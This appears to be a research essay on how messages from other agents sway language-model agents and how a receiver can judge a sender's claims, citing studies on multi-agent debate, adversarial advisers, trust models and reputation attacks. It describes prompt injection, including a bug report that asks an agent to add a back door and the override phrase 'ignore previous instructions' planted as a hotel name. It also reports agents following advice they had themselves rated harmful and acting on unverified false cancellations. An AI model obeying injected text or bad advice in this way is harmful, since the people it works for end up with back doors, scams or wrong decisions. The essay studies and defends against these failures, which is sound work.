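In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) looked for the moment when one agent's message changes another's answer. They used three small models whose inner workings can be inspected (Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B). Three copies of a model answered a question separately, then read each other's answers and reasoning and answered again, for three rounds. The questions covered knowledge, moral judgement and whether to help with risky requests. In a reflection control, the agents reconsidered their answers the same number of times without seeing the others' answers.

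An agent normally reads its peers' messages, writes out its reasoning, and then answers. Batra and colleagues took the cases in which an agent had changed its answer and made it answer right after reading, before writing any reasoning. They then checked whether this forced answer matched the one it had given after reasoning. In Qwen, 65.4 percent of the changed answers were already fixed at this point, compared with 22.3 percent in the reflection control. The figures were 52.4 and 35.4 percent in Llama, and 48.5 and 12.6 percent in Gemma.

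In many of these cases, the reasoning came after the decision. If a receiver changes its mind about a patch and then writes three paragraphs on why the code is sound, it may have already decided when it read the sender's message, so the paragraphs are weak evidence that it checked anything. But between a third and a half of the changes were not fixed at the start, so the written reasoning sometimes affected the decision.

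Two further tests on Qwen inserted other text between the message and the forced answer. Repeating a neutral sentence about working carefully left the gap between debate and reflection at 47 points, while inserting the model's reasoning about a different question shrank it to under 5 points. Batra and colleagues conclude that not every text that looks like reasoning preserves the effect. But the gap shrank mainly because the reflection figure rose to 48 percent, while the debate figure only fell to about 53. Many of the questions have just two options, so an agent that drops its old answer for any reason will often switch to the new one. The unrelated reasoning probably caused agents to drop their old answers in both conditions, so the test provides little evidence about how durable the peers' influence was.

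These results don't by themselves show that language models are Spinozan, because an agent can decide early without being credulous. A person who reads a short, correct proof may rightly be convinced at once. The percentages cover every kind of changed answer, including beneficial peer adoption, where an agent corrects an error by adopting another agent's answer, and harmful peer adoption, where it adopts an error.

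Spinoza's view also predicts that a reader who rejects a claim believed it first. An agent that kept its answer after reading its peers should have leaned towards theirs at first and returned to its own while reasoning. Batra and colleagues checked a sample of agents that kept their answers, and 97 to 99 percent of them already gave their final answer when forced to respond immediately. This seems to fit Descartes's view better than Spinoza's, but it is not decisive, because some of those agents must have had peers who agreed with them and so had nothing to reject.

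### Arguments, conclusions and the odds

To measure influence more finely, Batra and colleagues compared the probabilities the model gave to two answers, its own previous one (X) and the one a disagreeing peer had given (Y). Their measure is

*m* = log *p*(Y) − log *p*(X),

which is the logarithm of the odds of the peer's answer against the agent's own. A message that raises *m* by some amount multiplies those odds by a fixed factor, just as a likelihood ratio does in Bayes' rule. The sender in the patch example has a likelihood ratio of 4, so its report should raise *m* by log 4, or about 1.39.

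In Qwen, reading the peers' full messages raised *m* by 1.95 on average, which multiplies the odds by about 7. The peers' answers without the reasoning multiplied the odds by 1.8, and the reasoning without the final line stating the answer multiplied them by 3.7. Measured in *m*, reasoning accounted for 69 percent of the two effects combined in Qwen and 60 percent in Gemma. On questions about values, it accounted for 66 to 70 percent in all three models. These figures probably overstate the effect of the argument itself, because an argument usually reveals its conclusion even without the last line.

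In Qwen, the two effects added up to almost exactly the effect of the full message. The full message had a larger effect than their sum in Llama and a smaller one in Gemma.

The full messages also influenced Gemma far more, raising *m* by 5.23, which multiplies the odds by nearly 190. The same kind of message is unlikely to be worth 7 to 1 as evidence for one small model and 190 to 1 for another, since in each case the peers are copies of the reader.

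An error of this size could easily change the decision about the patch. The sender's report justifies odds of only 4 to 1, below the threshold of 5 to 1 for merging. If the report moved a receiver as far as the peers moved Qwen, the receiver would arrive at 7 to 1, merge the patch, and lose 0.4 on average. It would have understood the message correctly but drawn too strong a conclusion from it.

### The apparent author of a message

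Batra and colleagues then varied who seemed to have written a message. In one test they swapped the agent's own previous response with a peer's, so that each appeared word for word under the other's label. In another they described the peer as either a tenured professor in the field or an ordinary member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown track record on similar questions. The table gives the factor by which each change multiplied the odds of the answer in question, calculated from their reported average changes in *m*.

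| Change | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label the peer's text as the agent's own | 2.1 | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| Move the text to a different place in the prompt | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Give the peer a strong record instead of a poor one | 1.8 | 2.4 | 6.7 |
| Make the peer a professor instead of an ordinary person | 1.1 | 1.0 | 2.2 |

These models favour text that they take to be their own, which is another reason to keep the sender's name attached to a claim. Without the name, the receiver may even give the claim more weight when reading its own notes.

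More encouragingly, all three models gave more weight to a history of right answers than to a title, which is weaker evidence. When the description combined a professorship with a poor record, the models trusted the message less than when they had no description. However, each "record" was only a phrase in the prompt. A sender that can write its own description can claim a strong record, so the receiver needs to get this information from another source.

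Of these experiments, the one with professors also comes closest to showing understanding without influence. A simple statistical test on Qwen's internal state could detect whether the prompt had called the peer a professor, with a score of 0.85 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yet the title hardly affected Qwen's answer. A title is not the same as the claim itself, but the result does show that a language model is not necessarily swayed by everything it takes in.

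### Cutting the link to the message

A language model processes text in small pieces, using a mechanism called attention to draw on earlier pieces. Batra and colleagues blocked this mechanism so that nothing after the peers' messages could draw on them. In Llama and Gemma, the block removed all of the peers' influence. (The measured figures were above 100 percent, meaning the block had a larger effect than replacing the messages with filler.) In Qwen, it removed 80 percent. Three quarters of Qwen's layers carry forward a running state of the text instead of using ordinary attention, and the block could not reach that state.

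Blocking the link only at the last step, where the model chooses its answer, also removed some of the influence, but at most about 30 percent. Most of it had already spread into the model's processing of the text between the messages and the answer. Blocking part of the agent's own earlier response, rather than the messages, made Qwen and Gemma more open to their peers, so removing text does not by itself explain the results.

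Hiding a message from a receiving agent only when it makes its decision is too late to remove the message's influence. Running the model again without the message removes it, as long as the agent's notes contain nothing written in response to the message. An inspector who looks only at attention could miss part of a peer's influence in models built like Qwen.

### Influence is easier to measure than belief

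None of this settles whether a language model believes what it reads. If belief is just a probability, then *m* comes close to measuring a change in belief, but only for one question, in one format, and while the agent can still see the message. A prompt that shows an agent its peers' answers and asks for a final answer may also encourage it to agree. The agent could go along with the group for the purposes of the exercise, like the lawyer in Soter's example.

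Porot and Mandelbaum use a more demanding definition of belief, based on its typical causes, such as perception, and its effects. A belief guides action and serves as a premise in further reasoning. By that standard, an agent that believed the patch worked would not only answer "yes" when asked, but also stop work on an alternative fix, expect an attempted attack to fail, and be surprised if the attack succeeded. Batra and colleagues did not test for effects like these.

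The human and machine experiments also measure different things. Gilbert's students answered from memory after the sentences were gone, and their mistakes were about what they had learned. The agents in the debates still had the messages in their context. People can't clear a message from memory as easily as a language model can lose one from its context. Reading a message doesn't change the model's weights, so the influence ends once the message and everything derived from it are gone from the context.

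The models were also small, with roughly 8 to 10 billion parameters each, and larger ones may behave differently, as the GPT-6 models did in the tests by Basta and colleagues. When three copies of one model talk to each other, a message may be unusually persuasive because it resembles what the recipient would have written. Mutual influence in such groups also makes the agents more likely to all be wrong together.

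A receiver does not need to settle the question of belief if it can measure how much a message influences it and compare that with the evidence. It could estimate the probability that the patch works before and after reading the report. For this sender, the estimate should go from 0.50 to 0.80. It could then read a second version that makes the same claim more forcefully. If the estimate rises to 0.90, the wording caused the extra increase, and the receiver has a reason to judge the claim in a separate context that leaves the wording out.

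## Judging a claim separately from the text that makes it

The receiver can keep a message's wording from affecting its judgment by dividing the work among several model calls, each with its own context. One call reads the message and records what the sender claims, and another judges the claim without seeing the message. If the judging call gets only "version 1 of the patch closes the flaw; basis: the project's tests all passed", its input is the same whether the patch report was plain or forceful, and the estimate stays at 0.80. Asking a single call to read the message and then disregard its tone is less promising, because models often settle on an answer as soon as they have read a message.

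### Agents that can judge advice but do not

Robinson and colleagues, in *Under the Influence*, gave agents four web navigation tasks, ten online commerce tasks and ten code merging tasks. In web navigation, the agent moved between real web pages, some of which carried viruses, to look for a safe download of a video game. In online commerce, it looked for the best of four listings for the same item and had to avoid a real scam. In code merging, it chose one of four pull requests, only one of which fixed a security flaw, and it could read the code but not run it.

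Six models played the agent: Grok 4.5, GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Claude Opus 4.8. At each step an adviser, played by GPT-5, sent the agent a sentence or two of argument. The adviser had the right answer and instructions to steer the agent towards or away from it. The agent was told only that the suggestion came from someone else.

Without advice, the models solved 71.2 percent of the tasks on average. Bad advice lowered this by 40.6 points and good advice raised it by 19.9. How well a model did without advice did not predict how well it did with bad advice. Claude Opus 4.8 lost 75 points in web navigation and only 10 in code merging, although there were only four web tasks, so each counted for 25 points.

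The researchers then asked the models to rate the advised action from −1 (completely against the goal) to +1 (the best possible step).

| Task | Solved without advice | With bad advice | With good advice | Rating of bad advice | Rating of good advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web navigation | 79% | 29% | 83% | −0.62 | +0.05 |
| Online commerce | 68% | 22% | 92% | −0.48 | +0.65 |
| Code merging | 67% | 41% | 98% | −0.32 | +0.92 |
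| Average | 71% | 31% | 91% | −0.47 | +0.54 |

The models could tell good advice from bad but still followed bad advice. Robinson and colleagues blame naive trust, which models may have picked up from training that rewards them for pleasing people. But the prompts told the agents to reply only with their choice and didn't ask them to rate the advice first, so they may never have judged the advice before choosing.

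Asking for a judgment is not always enough, though. In *Says Block, Still Acts* (2026), models of three designs judged that an action should be blocked and still preferred it. In *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness*, Chugh, Singh and colleagues (2026) had agents schedule meetings for professors and students. One agent passed on false news that another appointment had been cancelled, and the agents that received it changed their calendars, sometimes after noting that the cancellation was unverified.

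Agents do better when they can look a claim up. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026), some tasks included a claim that was either true or contradicted by exactly one record. When the claim was false, 27 agents went ahead in under a third of runs, compared with about two thirds when nobody had made the claim, apparently because stating it prompted them to check. The newest models never acted on a false claim. But a claim that one record can disprove is an easier test than an argument written to persuade.

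### How the vigilance harness works

Robinson and colleagues built a program they call a vigilance harness so that the rating would have an effect. It queries the model three times, in separate contexts. In the first query, the model reads the advice and reduces it to an action, such as "merge B". In the second, it rates that action without seeing the advice, giving a number *v* between −1 and +1. In the third, it chooses an action of its own without seeing the advice or the rating.

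Ordinary code then combines the results. It keeps a trust value for the adviser, λ (lambda), which runs from 0 to 1 and starts at 0.5. The rating becomes two likelihoods, one for a helpful adviser and one for a harmful one:

ℓ(helpful) = (1 + *v*) / 2

ℓ(harmful) = 1 − ℓ(helpful)

Bayes' rule turns these into a new probability *P* that the adviser is helpful:

*P* = ℓ(helpful) λ / [ℓ(helpful) λ + ℓ(harmful) (1 − λ)]

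The code does not jump straight to *P* but moves part of the way:

new λ = λ + α |*v*| (*P* − λ)

Here α sets the step size, and |*v*| is the size of the rating regardless of its sign, so a rating near zero hardly changes the trust value.

The last quantity is τ (tau), an estimate of how often the agent is right on its own. The agent's own choice scores τ, the advised action scores λ, and an action that is both scores τ + λ. The agent takes the action with the highest score, so if the two choices differ, it follows the adviser only when λ is greater than τ.

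Take an agent with τ = 0.7 and α = 0.5, whose adviser keeps giving advice that it rates at +0.54. The likelihoods are 0.77 and 0.23. After the first piece, *P* is 0.77 and the trust value becomes

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.54 × (0.77 − 0.5) = 0.573.

The next three pieces take it to 0.639, 0.698 and 0.748. The agent therefore keeps its own choice three times and follows contrary advice only after it has received four good pieces, including the current one.

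Many decisions come only once, like the decision about the patch. Starting from 0.5, the equations for the first piece of advice simplify to

λ = 0.5 + *v* |*v*| / 4,

which cannot go above 0.75 or below 0.25. An agent that is right more than three quarters of the time will never follow contrary advice in a one-shot task, even if it gives that advice a perfect rating. With τ at 0.7, it needs a rating of about 0.9.

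The experiments fit this calculation. When the researchers fixed τ at 0.8, good advice left the scores at 68 percent in code merging and 70 percent in online commerce, almost the same as with no advice. At 0.5, where any positive rating is enough, the scores were 100 and 93 percent. At 0.2, below the lowest value λ can reach in one step, bad advice reduced both scores to zero.

Over a longer exchange, the harness can let the agent follow advice it has just judged to be harmful. After five pieces of advice rated +0.54, λ is 0.792. If the sixth is rated −0.47, λ falls only to 0.741, which is still above 0.7, so the agent follows it. The experiments would not have revealed this, because each adviser was either always helpful or always harmful. A simple fix would be to refuse any advice with a negative rating.

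The decision rule also compares λ with τ in the same way no matter how much harm a bad merge would do, unless the rating itself reflects that harm.

### The harness compared with a warning

A much simpler remedy is to warn the agent. Robinson and colleagues added a note to the prompt saying that the recommendation "can either be helpful or manipulative" and that the agent should follow it only if it believed the recommendation was correct. When the advice was bad, the warning raised scores by an average of 18.1 points and the harness by 36.4. In code merging, the warning raised them by less than one point and the harness by 22.5. When the advice was good, both lowered scores, the warning by 15.6 points and the harness by 17.2.

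| Protection | Solved with bad advice | Solved with good advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 91% |
| Warning in the prompt | 49% | 76% |
| Vigilance harness | 67% | 74% |

An agent that never read the advice would have scored 71 percent in both columns. As set up for this comparison, the harness works mostly by bringing the agent's scores close to that baseline, and it keeps about 3 of the 20 points that good advice could have added.

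A lower τ brings the agent closer to vigilance. In code merging with τ at 0.5, the agent scored 55 percent with bad advice, 100 percent with good advice, and 67 percent alone. Whether that setting is better depends on how common bad advice is and how much harm it does. With stakes like those of the patch, the cautious setting is easier to defend.

The harness also uses more computation than the warning, and how well it works is limited by the accuracy of its ratings. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, the models were worse at recognising bad moves, and the warning worked better than the harness when the advice was bad.

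### Readers that pass on only fixed kinds of data

Security researchers arrived at a similar division of labour while working on prompt injection, in which someone hides an instruction in text that an agent reads for information, and the agent obeys it. For example, a bug report might describe a real fault and then ask the agent to add a back door.

Judging a claim separately from the text that makes it is difficult for a language model because it receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream. Developers can mark the untrusted part and attach a warning, but *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) concludes that such labels "do not create a hard security boundary". *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) suggests why. It measured the internal representations of instructions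 and user text in Llama 3.1 8B and found that they grew more distinct in the early layers, then more alike again towards the output.

*ASIDE* (2025) describes a change to the model itself that marks which text is data. Each piece of text enters a model as a list of numbers, and the method rotates that list by 90 degrees if the text is data, so the mark is present from the first layer onwards. This reduced successful attacks without special safety training. The tests covered only single exchanges, where it is clear which text is an instruction. This is often unclear in messages between agents, because they may legitimately contain requests.

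The alternative is to keep the text away from whatever makes the decision. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) starts from Simon Willison's "Dual LLM" pattern, in which a quarantined model reads untrusted text but cannot act, while a privileged model acts but cannot read the text. The quarantined model's results go into variables that the user can open but the privileged model cannot. This works for summarising email but is useless to a receiver whose decision depends on what the message says.

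Jacob and colleagues let the quarantined model pass on only four kinds of data: whole numbers, decimal numbers, true-or-false values, and items from a list fixed in advance. None of these can carry a new instruction. For example, a shopping agent gets two scores from 0 to 10 for each product review, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for how relevant it is. In all three systems they built, no injected instruction succeeded. The shopping and scheduling agents did their jobs as well as before, but the bug-fixing agent's success rate fell from 68.3 to 45.0 percent because it no longer received the bug report's explanation of the problem, only a category, an estimate of the difficulty and a list of suspicious lines.

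*Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to conversations between agents. A model converts each incoming message into fields, such as price per night or room type. Ordinary code then checks every field and deletes anything the format does not allow. A name can contain any text, including instructions, so the code replaces names with labels. A hotel named "ignore previous instructions" appears to the receiving agent as "hotel_3".

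A second filter limits what the receiver knows about its own user. Together the two filters cut the success rate of manipulation attempts against GPT-5 from 60 to 3 percent across travel, property and insurance tasks. In one case, an outside agent used urgent language and promises of high returns to push a property $35,000 over the user's budget. The receiver saw only the property's type, price and number of bedrooms, and asked for something cheaper.

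Neither system can verify that a field is true. A made-up price passes if it is a number in the right range. Abdelnabi and colleagues concede that a false offer may even be harder to doubt once its pushy wording is removed. The reader could perhaps report the pushiness in a separate field. Most of the manipulation that still got through involved real, correctly described products that the user did not need.

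### What the receiver loses without the reasons

How much a receiver loses by not seeing the sender's reasons depends on whether it already has the evidence. Zhang and Wu (2026), in *What Do Rationales Communicate?*, gave a checking model the relevant passages and a proposed answer for 400 questions, and varied only the explanation that came with the answer. Compared with no explanation, a sound one changed the accuracy of the final answers by at most one point. Explanations with a planted error changed a different judgment, whether the evidence supported the answer, in 34 to 55 percent of cases when the prompt asked the model to check the explanation, and in 10 to 22 percent when it did not.

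Some of those changes were reasonable, since an answer with a false explanation deserves some doubt. But the model also accepted many faulty explanations. Human readers looked at ten of these and rejected or could not confirm nine. Since the model already had the passages, the explanations could help it little and could mislead it.

The bug-fixing agent was in the opposite position, because the report's explanation was itself evidence, and the agent could not easily get it elsewhere.

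Reasons can also be evidence about the sender. Suppose that the sender of the patch includes a specific account of the fault in 60 percent of its reports on good patches and 30 percent of its reports on bad ones. With its usual rates of announcing a fix, 0.80 and 0.20, the likelihood ratio for a report with such an account is

(0.80 × 0.60) / (0.20 × 0.30) = 0.48 / 0.06 = 8.

That justifies merging, with an average gain of 0.67 per merged patch. Such reports come with 27 percent of all patches, so a receiver that merges only those patches gains an average of 0.18 per patch received. A receiver that strips out the account is back at 0.80, so it rejects every patch and gains nothing.

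A yes-or-no field for "gives a specific account" would keep the 0.18 only until senders learned to write specific accounts of bad patches too. A field for the file and line numbers is more reliable because the receiver can check them. An argument such as "this function never receives outside input" can be recorded as its own claim, so the receiver can check it separately.

Hiding the reasoning behind a claim reduces its influence but does not eliminate it. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) selected cases where agents were prone to adopt errors. In those cases, agents adopted a wrong answer 87.0 percent of the time when it came with reasoning written for the question, and 64.4 percent of the time when they saw only the answer.

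### Messages sent as hidden state

All of these designs need a readable message to convert, but some agents now communicate without one. As a language model reads, it stores intermediate results for each piece of text in a key-value cache to avoid computing them again. *KVMARK* (2026) explains that if two agents run on the same model, one can pass its cache to the other, which then continues as if it had read the text itself.

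Sending hidden state can work considerably better than sending text. In *When Latent Agents Lie*, Brito and Baquero (2026) divided the evidence for each question among several agents, which reported to a coordinator. On 7,405 questions, a small Qwen model gave exactly the right answer 45.0 percent of the time when the agents sent hidden state and 24.4 percent when they sent short written statements.

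But a cache contains no sentence that the receiver could record as "the sender says the patch works", so a quarantined reader has nothing to turn into fields and the judging call has no stated claim to rate. The receiver also skips the stage at which it might have understood the claim and rejected it. It starts from the results of the sender's reading, and nothing in them marks them as the sender's.

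Brito and Baquero had each agent send a short written statement along with its hidden state, so that a checker had something to inspect. The statement could look sensible even when the hidden state was corrupt, and filtering out agents with suspicious statements left accuracy far below normal. Looking for unusual numbers in the hidden state caught crude tampering but missed careful tampering. A cryptographic check for messages changed in transit accepted all 774 honest messages and rejected all 295 changed ones, but a corrupt state would still pass if a dishonest sender produced it and sealed it correctly.

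An agent that receives claims from unfamiliar agents can refuse hidden states and require a written claim. Agents within one organisation face less risk of deceit and can gain more from the extra accuracy of hidden states, but an honest mistake in a hidden state is just as hard to detect.

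## Estimating how reliable a sender is

In the patch example, the receiver knew that the sender announces a fix for 80 percent of its good patches and 20 percent of its bad ones. In practice, the receiver has to estimate these rates from the sender's past claims and from what it can learn about the sender's skills and motives.

### Competence, honesty and interest

A sender can make a false claim because it doesn't know the truth or because it is lying, so psychologists distinguish vigilance about competence from vigilance about motives. *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu et al., 2025) divides motives into intentions (whether the speaker wants to help or manipulate the listener) and incentives (whether the speaker gains from being believed).

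The sender of the patch may be incompetent and rely on tests that never run the faulty code. It may be dishonest and not have run the tests. Or its operator may earn a fee for every merged patch, which gives the sender an interest in having the patch accepted. This interest does not make the sender's claims false, but it may lead even an honest sender to stop looking for problems once the tests pass.

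An incompetent sender tends to make mistakes on difficult subjects, whatever the stakes, while a dishonest one makes false claims when lying benefits it, which is often when the receiver has most to lose. If two of a sender's last ten claims were false, the count alone does not show whether the sender is incompetent or dishonest.

A receiver cannot establish how reliable a sender is just by asking it. Basta and colleagues point out that a sender can make claims about itself without giving anything up, so those claims are weak evidence if the sender's goals may differ from the receiver's. Such claims can still mislead models. The small models that Batra and colleagues tested, for example, gave considerable weight to a single phrase describing a peer's record.

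### Trusting a sender on some questions and not others

A doctor tells a patient that she has a throat infection and that the jewel in her necklace is not a diamond. The patient should probably believe the diagnosis and ignore the comment about the jewel. *Trust as a Precursor to Belief Revision* (Booth and Hunter, 2018) uses this example to introduce a model of competence in which the receiver accepts only part of a claim.

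The receiver lists the possible states of the world and groups together states that it does not trust the sender to tell apart. When a claim arrives, the receiver accepts only that the real state is in a group containing at least one state where the claim is true. Within those groups, it keeps as much of its earlier belief as it can.

Suppose the sender writes that its patch closes the flaw and does not slow the program down. There are four possible states:

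| | Speed unchanged | Program slower |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw closed | A | B |
| Flaw open | C | D |

The receiver trusts this sender on security but not on speed, so its groups are {A, B} and {C, D}. The claim is true only in state A. Since the receiver does not trust the sender to tell A from B, it accepts only "A or B", meaning that the flaw is closed. If it expected the patch to slow the program down before hearing the claim, it still expects that afterward. If it trusted the sender on neither question, all four states would form one group and the claim would not change its beliefs.

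This model treats trust as all or nothing, but it combines easily with probabilities. The receiver can raise its estimate that the flaw is closed from 0.50 to 0.80 and leave its estimate about speed unchanged.

A claim can be false as a whole and still be useful. Singleton (2021), in *A Logic of Expertise*, imagines an economist who says that a vaccine will help the economy and that it causes health problems. If only the first part is true, the whole statement is false, but the part within the economist's expertise is correct. Singleton also distinguishes expertise, which is a fact about the source, from trust, which is the receiver's opinion of the source and may be mistaken.

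A list of topics would be enough for the doctor and the economist, but Booth and Hunter use groups of states because some sources know a combination of facts without knowing each fact. In their example, a lamp takes two batteries and shines brightly if both work, dimly if one works, and not at all if neither does. You supply one battery, which you believe is good, and a rival supplies the other. The rival tests the lamp in private and tells you that their battery works. You should not accept this because the rival may have seen a dim light and assumed that yours was the dead battery. If the rival says instead that their own battery is dead, you should believe them.

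One weakness of the method, which Booth and Hunter prove, is that a sender can fail to convince you with one claim but succeed with a stronger one. The rival who fails with "my battery works" can succeed with "both batteries work", because you do trust the rival to recognise a bright light. Booth and Hunter consider this a natural consequence of trusting someone to draw a distinction. It is more worrying among strangers, since a sender can benefit from claiming more than it has seen.

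The model is also limited to competence. An earlier version, *Belief Revision and Trust* (Hunter, 2014), notes that a suspected liar needs different treatment, because the receiver has little reason to believe any part of a liar's message. It also adds degrees of trust. For example, a family doctor and a specialist can both recognise skin cancer, but the patient trusts the specialist more. If they disagree, the patient raises the level of trust required until the reports no longer conflict, which leaves only the specialist's diagnosis.

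### Turning a track record into a number

To decide how far to trust a sender on one kind of claim, the receiver can count how often it has been right. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, begin with a receiver that knows nothing about a sender and considers every level of reliability from 0 to 1 equally likely. After the sender has been right *r* times and wrong *s* times, the probability that its next claim is right is:

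(*r* + 1) / (*r* + *s* + 2)

A sender's reliability can be estimated by adding one imaginary correct claim and one imaginary wrong claim to its record. A new sender then starts at 1/2, and one correct claim raises the estimate to 2/3. Without the imaginary claims, the percentage of correct claims would be 100% after that one claim.

Suppose the receiver has checked ten earlier patches that this sender claimed were fixes, and eight worked and two did not. The formula gives 9/12, or 0.75. This is a little below the 0.80 used so far because ten claims are not much evidence. At 0.75, merging is worth 12 × 0.75 − 10 = −1 on average, so the receiver should check the patch or reject it. With the same two errors, the sender would need 15 correct claims to pass the threshold of 0.83. A sender with no errors needs only five correct claims, which give 6/7, or 0.86.

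The formula also shows how uncertain the estimate is. After 8 right and 2 wrong, there is a 27 percent chance that the sender's true rate is above 0.83. The value of merging today depends only on the average, but this uncertainty means that more evidence might change the decision. In *TRAVOS* (Teacy, Patel and colleagues, 2006), the receiver calculates the probability that the true rate lies within some margin of its estimate. For this sender, that probability is 58 percent with a margin of 0.1. If the probability is too low, the receiver asks other agents about the sender.

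The 0.75 already reflects how many of the sender's earlier patches were good. If half were, the odds before the sender's claim were 1 to 1, and the claim raised them to 3 to 1, a likelihood ratio of 3. If the next patch addresses a harder flaw, of a kind that only a quarter of patches fix, the odds start at 1 to 3. The claim multiplies them by 3, so the probability that the patch is good is only 0.50. A record built on easy work therefore overstates how reliable the sender's claims are on hard work. Teacy and colleagues avoid this by counting only dealings with similar obligations.

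Another difficulty is that a receiver that rejects a patch unchecked never finds out whether it was good, so the sender's record stops growing and an estimate of 0.75 stays at 0.75. Merging the patch into the test copy solves this at little risk. The receiver sees how the patch turns out, and at 0.75 the merge has an expected value of 2 × 0.75 − 0.25 = +1.25.

### Letting old evidence fade

ElSalamouny (2009) points out that the basic formula assumes a sender's reliability never changes. But an AI agent's reliability may change abruptly, because its operator can replace the underlying model and keep the agent's name.

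Jøsang and Ismail use a forgetting factor between 0 and 1 to give older results less weight. Each time a new result arrives, the receiver multiplies its counts of right and wrong claims by the factor, then adds the new result. With a factor of 0.9, the sender's record of 8 right claims and 2 wrong ones gives an estimated reliability of 0.66 if the two errors were its latest claims and 0.79 if they were its first.

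Forgetting old evidence limits how high a sender's estimated reliability can go. With a factor of 0.9, the receiver never holds more than ten claims' worth of evidence, so even a perfect sender's estimate cannot rise above 11/12. With a factor of 0.75, it never holds more than four claims' worth, which caps the estimate at 0.83, and the receiver has to check every patch.

### What other agents say about the sender

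When the receiver has little experience with a sender, it can ask other agents about that sender. Suppose another agent, the reporter, says that all 18 patches it received from this sender worked. If the receiver simply adds these to its own 8 right and 2 wrong, it gets 27/30, or 0.90, and merges the patch. But the reporter's statement is itself a claim, and the reporter may be careless or colluding with the sender.

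Jøsang and Ismail discount such reports with a method from what became known as subjective logic. It divides an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1:

belief = *r* / (*r* + *s* + 2)

disbelief = *s* / (*r* + *s* + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (*r* + *s* + 2)

The reporter's opinion of the sender is 0.90 belief, no disbelief and 0.10 uncertainty. If the reporter has been right three times and wrong once in what it told the receiver about other agents, the receiver's belief in the reporter is 3/6, or 0.50. The receiver multiplies the reporter's belief and disbelief by 0.50 and treats the rest as uncertainty. The result is 0.45 belief and 0.55 uncertainty, which is equivalent to about 1.6 right claims, down from 18 before the discount. Adding those 1.6 claims to the receiver's own record gives 0.78, and the receiver does not merge.

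The discount also limits the benefit of exaggerating, because this reporter's word counts for at most two good patches, no matter how many it claims to have seen.

TRAVOS, built by Teacy and colleagues, weighs a reporter's opinion by what happened after the reporter gave similar ones. It sorts opinions into five bands. A report that 18 out of 18 patches were good gives an estimated success rate of 0.95, which falls in the top band, from 0.8 to 1. If the receiver has acted on four of the reporter's earlier opinions in this band, and three of those dealings went well and one badly, there is a 26 percent chance that the true success rate behind such opinions lies in the band. TRAVOS weakens the opinion accordingly, counting the 18 good patches as about 1.3 right and 0.4 wrong, so the receiver's estimate stays at 0.75.

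Teacy and colleagues tested their system, TRAVOS, with 101 simulated service providers and 20 reporters, some of which gave the most misleading reports they could. They compared it with a version of Jøsang and Ismail's system that ignores opinions far from the average. When half the reporters lied, both systems still beat an agent that rated every provider at 0.5. When all of them lied, both did worse than that agent, though TRAVOS was less affected and improved with experience. Ignoring unusual opinions works only while most reporters are honest, and the only reporters vouching for a sender with no real history may be its accomplices.

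Relying on reputation can also hurt a receiver that is still learning which reporters to believe. A receiver that used reporters' opinions did worse than one that relied on its own experience when half the reporters were lying and there were only 10 past dealings per reporter. The difference disappeared at 20 dealings per reporter.

### How senders cheat

A sender can build a good record by being honest and then tell one large lie. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had gained good ratings through honest sales and by rating each other favourably. The buyer became suspicious just before the purchase.

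In the patch example, a sender that submits five working fixes, even trivial ones, can get a sixth patch merged unchecked. If that patch is bad, the loss equals the gain from five good merges. Giving older results less weight doesn't help, because the sender's record is perfect until it lies.

One defence is to weight each result by what was at stake. If a trivial fix counts as a tenth of a claim, the sender needs 41 of them to pass the threshold. This slows attackers, but it slows honest agents that do small jobs just as much. The threshold also gives some protection because it rises with the possible loss. If the loss from a bad merge were 100 instead of 10, a sender with no errors would need 50 correct claims. But these calculations all assume that a sender is equally honest whether it would gain a lot or a little from lying. No number of small honest claims can establish that, so the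 receiver should check claims with very high stakes whatever the sender's record.

A sender with a bad record can start again under a new name. If 2 of its 10 patches worked, its estimate is 0.25, too low even for the test copy. A new name resets the estimate to 0.50, which is high enough for the test copy. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (1999) studied communities where anyone can do this. Cooperation survives there if newcomers accept poor treatment until they have a record. This is unfair to honest newcomers, but Friedman and Resnick proved that no other stable arrangement does significantly better in their model, where players are numerous, meet at random and occasionally make mistakes.

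The patch receiver already imposes such dues on newcomers, since it checks their work before merging it. Friedman and Resnick also consider an entry fee, which makes a new name expensive but excludes people who expect to gain little. Another option is to give each person one free name that they cannot replace, which requires someone to make sure that nobody gets a second.

Anthropic notes that operators can copy or repurpose an AI agent at will. A copy with different instructions could present the original's good record as its own. A record is therefore most informative if it names the model version and the operator, and starts afresh when either changes. However, this means honest operators have to build a new record after every upgrade.

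Finally, an attacker can invent a crowd of agents to vouch for it, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. Ten invented reporters that each claim 18 good patches would raise the sender's estimate to 0.98 if the receiver just added up the numbers. Discounting stops the simplest version of this attack, because a reporter with no record has a belief of zero and adds nothing. But the attacker can first build a record for each reporter by having it make a few accurate statements about well-known agents. Ten reporters that had each made three accurate statements and one inaccurate one would raise the estimate to 0.89, which is enough for a merge.

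Jøsang and Ismail's method assumes that opinions are independent, which isn't true when one operator controls all the agents giving them. If certificates tie agents to their operator, the receiver can count everything from that operator as a single opinion. This makes an attack harder but still possible, because the operator can register several companies. It also excludes honest agents that have no certificate.

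### What a sender with an interest can credibly say

Besides checking a sender's track record, a receiver that knows what the sender wants can work out in advance how much the sender's words can convey. The classic result is in *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), which studies a sender that knows something the receiver needs to know but would like a slightly different decision than the receiver would. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare uses the example of advisers who always want a little more military spending or a slightly lower interest rate than the person they advise.

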